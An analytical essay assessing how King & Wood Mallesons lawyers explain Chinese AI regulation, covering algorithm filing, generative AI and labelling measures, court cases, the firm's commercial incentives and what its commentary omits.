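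In their 2025 chapter, the firm's lawyers say that one of the regulators' concerns is Chinese companies introducing foreign generative AI "without due process". As an example of enforcement, they cite Chongqing, where the local CAC shut down 142 websites, removed 21 apps and opened 11 penalty cases in the first half of 2024. But those figures cover all kinds of illegal online activity, and the lawyers do not say how many of the cases involved AI.

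### How the advice changed between 2022 and 2025

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2022* (2022) was published in May 2022, when only the Algorithm Provisions were in force. The team wrote its 2023 Chambers chapter while the generative AI rules were still a draft, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024) was the first edition published after they took effect. By 2025 the lawyers had four sets of AI rules and a growing number of court cases to explain.

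In the collection's 2022 articles, the firm's lawyers mostly advise companies on getting organised. They tell companies to put someone in charge of algorithms, list the important ones, note what data each uses and how far it influences users, and draft a self-assessment report for the filing. They also recommend an ethics committee with members from the technical, security and legal departments. The evidence of enforcement available to them was mostly regulators' warnings.

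By 2025 the lawyers were more concerned with who is liable when AI causes harm. They discuss one case in which a court ordered a company to pay RMB 800,000 because its AI video tool distributed clips from a television series. In another, a court found that an AI copy of a woman's voice infringed her rights because listeners could still recognise her. They also describe a lawsuit, then unresolved, that four illustrators brought against an AI painting service for training on their work.

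The lawyers' advice has become most cautious about training data. They call it "highly controversial" to train a model on personal information that a company collected for ordinary business. If someone asks the company to delete their data, the law does not explicitly require it to delete the whole model, but the lawyers think whether it must do so depends on the circumstances.

The 2025 chapter contains errors, so its details are worth checking before relying on them. The lawyers cite Articles 23 and 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law for the rights to correct and delete data, but those rights are in Articles 46 and 47. They give Alibaba's 2021 competition fine as "CNY18,228 billion", a thousand times the real figure of RMB 18.228 billion. They also call the Generative AI Measures the world's first "law" on generative AI, though the Measures are only a departmental rule.

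### Rules since 2025

In March 2025 the CAC issued new labelling measures alongside a mandatory national standard. The measures, in force since 1 September 2025, build on the Deep Synthesis Provisions and require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a line of text under an answer. An implicit label is in the file's metadata, where software can read it. The bookseller therefore has to label its chatbot's answers visibly, and if the chatbot also makes pictures that customers can download, each file needs both kinds. The firm's lawyers welcomed the measures as easier to carry out than the earlier duties. Platforms that spread content now have labelling duties too, not only the companies that generate it.

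A chatbot with a human-like personality may also come under the 2026 measures on human-like interactive services, which 解 and colleagues include in their survey.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. In it, the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article matters mainly because it puts AI into one of the three basic laws for the first time. It does not create a new filing duty or fine for companies like the bookseller.

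In their 2025 chapter, the firm's lawyers noted that the State Council had included a general AI law in its plan for 2024. In August 2026, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reported that China had still not enacted one.

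## What a compliance lawyer's view shows and leaves out

Algorithm filing is the duty to register certain algorithms with the CAC. It is a good test of how the firm's lawyers explain a rule, because the CAC and independent researchers have also written about it. The firm's accounts below come from its 2023 collection and guide chapters, not from the blog.

### Three accounts of algorithm filing

In their review of 2022, Ning, Wu and colleagues treat filing as a procedure. They explain who has to file, what to enter in the CAC's online system and how many working days a company has. Their only explanation for the rule is that filing is the first step in governing recommendation algorithms and carries out an earlier government guideline.

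The Cyberspace Administration of China gives the official justification in *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, an explanatory text from March 2022. According to this text, services that can shape public opinion involve "national security risks" and therefore must also file with the authorities and assess themselves. The text describes filing as a way to collect information for the authorities, make some of it public and encourage companies to govern themselves, but it doesn't cover paperwork or deadlines.

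In *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) see filing as a form of disclosure that helps regulators foresee and control risks. They also ask what legal effect a filing has, which neither the lawyers' review nor the CAC's text explains. In their view, the rules don't make clear whether registration affects a company's liability beforehand or only after something has gone wrong.

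Chinese researchers have similar doubts. Liu Tianlong (2025), a law student in Chongqing, argues that disputes over the legal nature of filing hinder the system, and that the rules neither clearly limit what companies must submit nor provide a proper mechanism for publishing it. Liu would treat a filing as a plain record of fact. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article on filing for generative AI, partly blames the authorities for not fully carrying out their own filing duties. It recommends that they tell applicants what to correct.

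The firm's lawyers answer the question about legal effect in a way that is more useful to a company planning a launch than the academic dispute. In their 2025 chapter for Chambers and Partners, they call algorithm filing and the separate filing for generative AI services "regulatory approvals". The Chinese word for filing, 备案, suggests only putting something on record, and the Algorithm Provisions let a company file after launch. But the lawyers report that local regulators have ordered companies to stop offering generative AI services launched without the required filing.

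The lawyers also report that by the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 2,841 deep synthesis filings in ten batches, and that 302 generative AI services had completed their own filing. Zou and Zhang write that the companies required to file are "typically the larger social media platforms". That claim is hard to reconcile with 2,841 filings, even if many companies filed several algorithms.

A Guangzhou government guide lists four filing documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. The firm's 2022 list follows the wording of the rule and omits the first two. But the lawyers are more accurate than the guide about who must file. The guide extends the duty to every company that uses recommendation algorithms in an internet service. In a comment still visible in the file, a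 reviewer quotes the article that limits that duty.

### What the lawyers know from practice

Practical experience also helps clarify the status of the *Basic Requirements* of February 2024. Zou and Zhang call them mandatory. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the firm's lawyers say they are not. The lawyers add that companies have a strong incentive to follow the requirements anyway, because they serve as the working guide for a generative AI filing.

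Their 2022 advice on data exports is similarly practical and goes beyond listing the required documents. An exporter that finds weaknesses in its case for sending data abroad should include in its application a specific plan for fixing them, and try to finish the work within the period allowed.

Lawyers need time to gain experience with a new rule, however, so an alert from its first weeks is mostly a close reading of the text. When 解 and 赵 of Han Kun wrote about generative AI filing in August 2023, they said they were relying on the rules and "limited practical experience".

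The value of the firm's contact with officials is harder to judge. Chambers quotes an unnamed source who praises its "close engagement with legislators", and Ning says she advised on the drafting of all three data laws. But neither the 2022 review nor the 2025 chapter reports anything an official told the lawyers. The contact may well improve their judgment, but a reader can't distinguish its effect from that of ordinary legal skill.

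Later events are a better test. Jia writes that the *Basic Requirements* were the first document from a national body to specify what a security assessment should cover. This supports the lawyers' 2022 complaint that the rules were vague about what to assess. Their forecast about a general AI law has been less accurate. In 2025 they thought a draft "may soon be tabled for formal deliberation", but China still had no such law in August 2026.

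Some of the guide chapters also need better editing. In the China chapter of Global Legal Insights' *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2022), Ning and Wu write that China is still preparing a personal information protection law, but elsewhere they cite that law as already enacted. The first statement is probably left over from an earlier edition.

### The interest in selling compliance work

The firm is open about its commercial interest. In the 2023 collection, it describes its digital-economy centre as turning advanced research into legal services and products "of commercial value". Its entry in the 2025 guide lists help with self-assessment and algorithm registration, duties that its lawyers also explain, among the team's services.

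This could lead the lawyers to advise companies to do too much. In the 2022 review, they suggest that a company just below the threshold for an export security assessment could also prepare an application. The CAC relaxed the thresholds in March 2024, so some of that preparation would have been wasted.

In the lawyers' defence, nobody could count on that change in 2022, and a growing company might soon have passed the old threshold. They are also fairly restrained about algorithm filing and stress that not every provider has to do it. 王 and 杨, two lawyers at another Chinese firm, Guantao, take a broader view in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*. They advise that any service giving information to the public may count as able to shape opinion. They say this reflects their experience, so it may be good advice, but it also brings in more clients.

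### Caution towards the regulator

The firm regularly acts for clients in matters that the CAC oversees, which gives it a reason not to annoy the regulator. Legal 500 reports that the firm advised AstraZeneca on a data export filing and Amer Sports on cybersecurity review for a share listing.

Parts of the 2022 review are deferential. At the end, the lawyers borrow a phrase from official policy to applaud China's contribution to a "community of common destiny" in the virtual world. They recall that they once championed an internet of freedom, equality, openness and sharing, and then say they believe that "compliance creates value".

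They are much franker about companies. In their 2022 chapter, Ning and Wu name the food delivery companies Ele.me and Meituan and describe how the companies' algorithms put riders in danger. The algorithms didn't allow for weather, road conditions or traffic lights, so riders ran red lights to meet impossible deadlines. At Meituan, if a rider's share of late deliveries reached 3%, everyone at the same distribution centre lost money. The chapter spends far more space on this than on algorithm filing, which it mentions in a single clause.

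The lawyers are gentler on the government's own use of AI. In the 2025 chapter, they describe the benefits of smart traffic systems and digital administration. They also report that a court let a railway company scan passengers' faces without separate consent, on public safety grounds, but required the company to inform them. They don't discuss whether the exemption is too wide.

This does not prove that the lawyers are afraid of the CAC, whose rules they criticise quite often. In 2025, for example, they wrote that companies face "grey areas amidst unclear enforcement rules". They also argue that neither consent nor the exception for public information is a suitable legal basis for training AI on personal data. But these are complaints that a rule is vague or hard to follow, and the lawyers rarely ask whether the state should have the power at all.

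Other legal publications are blunter about the state's aims. Ashurst, an international law firm, describes China as balancing innovation against "maintaining control of the technology sector". According to a Legal 500 guide, the main concern behind the Algorithm Provisions is that algorithms could manipulate public opinion and user behaviour.

### Content control, enforcement and severe risks

Political control of content is the clearest gap. Article 1 of the Algorithm Provisions lists promoting "core socialist values" among the rule's aims, just before protecting national security. The firm's lawyers never mention these values in their 2025 chapter. Their section on content moderation is mainly about hallucinations, meaning output that sounds plausible but is false. Their examples of harmful content are rumours, obscenity and improper comments on disasters. They come closest to politics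 with the word "ideology", in a list of things one AI testing tool checks.

The 2022 review is more open, giving "ideological security" as one reason for new content rules. That passage concerns comment sections, account names and pop-up windows, and the review does not connect it to algorithm filing. Zou and Zhang, by contrast, see concern about content as common to all three AI regulations. They do not mention core socialist values either, so the absence of that phrase alone is weak evidence.

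The format partly explains the omission. The main part of a Chambers chapter follows a fixed set of topics, and the lawyers answer three times that a topic does not apply in China. But they also wrote a freer section on trends, where they discussed AI tools that test other AI. The omission is a problem even for clients, since a company can't prepare a chatbot for filing without knowing which political content the authorities forbid.

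Enforcement gets more space, but the coverage is one-sided. The 2025 chapter gives figures for approvals but not for refusals or waiting times, and the lawyers name no company that regulators penalised for failing to file. They may be protecting clients' confidences, and the CAC may not publish the figures.

The firm's lawyers also don't ask whether regulators can check what companies tell them. An IT professional raises this problem in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of a Chinese article from 2022. If illegal content appears on a platform, its review process has obviously failed, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm show up only in statistics, over a long time and across many users. A regulator may therefore struggle to tell whether a company really audited its algorithm. The writer also had trouble finding the new off switches in several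 big apps, even when looking for them. The lawyers warn that companies may have to give inspectors their data and models, but don't discuss what inspectors could learn from this material.

The lawyers barely mention the most severe AI risks. The 2025 chapter does not discuss people losing control of an advanced AI system or using one to build weapons. They briefly ask whether using AI to regulate AI will make things better or worse, and they list the broad risk categories in a 2024 safety framework. In fairness, they were explaining existing law, which mostly concerns content, data and consumers. Zou and Zhang do not discuss these dangers either, so the gap is not unique to lawyers.

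### A rival firm's alert

Duan and colleagues at Han Kun published a short client alert on the Generative AI Measures on 18 July 2023, five days after the Measures came out. Comparing it with the King & Wood Mallesons chapter helps to separate that chapter's firm's habits from those of law-firm writing in general, but the comparison is uneven because the chapter is a long survey from almost two years later.

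Both teams compare the draft with the final text, welcome the changes, and repeat the official description of China's approach as "inclusive and prudent". Neither mentions core socialist values. These traits are probably common in law firm commentary, at least among Chinese firms.

Han Kun is better on some details. Duan and colleagues noticed that the final text dropped the draft's requirement to verify users' identities. They guessed that this was because chatbots mostly hold conversations instead of publishing, and because companies that provide a model through an API may be unable to identify the end users. They sensibly warned that other internet rules might still require verification. They also linked the Measures' support for domestic chips and computing power to American restrictions, which the King & Wood Mallesons chapter doesn't discuss.

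The alert leaves out algorithm filing, which is in the same article of the Measures as the security assessment the alert discusses. The Measures took effect four weeks later. 解 and 赵 then wrote a separate note calling filing and assessment the core regulatory requirements, so a client who read only the alert would have missed one of them.

The Han Kun alert ends with unusually direct advice that companies should find creative ways to ease regulators' security concerns and so "win more institutional space" for the industry. The King & Wood Mallesons team is less direct about managing the regulator, but it also writes about delivery riders, competition law and ethics, which the alert does not cover.

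### Who cites the blog

There are no known citations of China Law Insight in scholarship or policy work, though a blog of its age has probably had some. Zou and Zhang cite nothing by the firm, Ning or Wu, although they do cite an informal source, a WeChat article on the draft of the Generative AI Measures. In its newsletter on the Measures, PwC cites an alert from a different law firm, Zhong Lun.

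The legal database vLex also carries the blog's posts in a collection called *King Wood & Mallesons (Blogs)*, which includes posts on antitrust guidelines, electronic evidence and China's plans for autonomous vehicles. This makes them easier for lawyers to find, but it isn't evidence that researchers rely on them.
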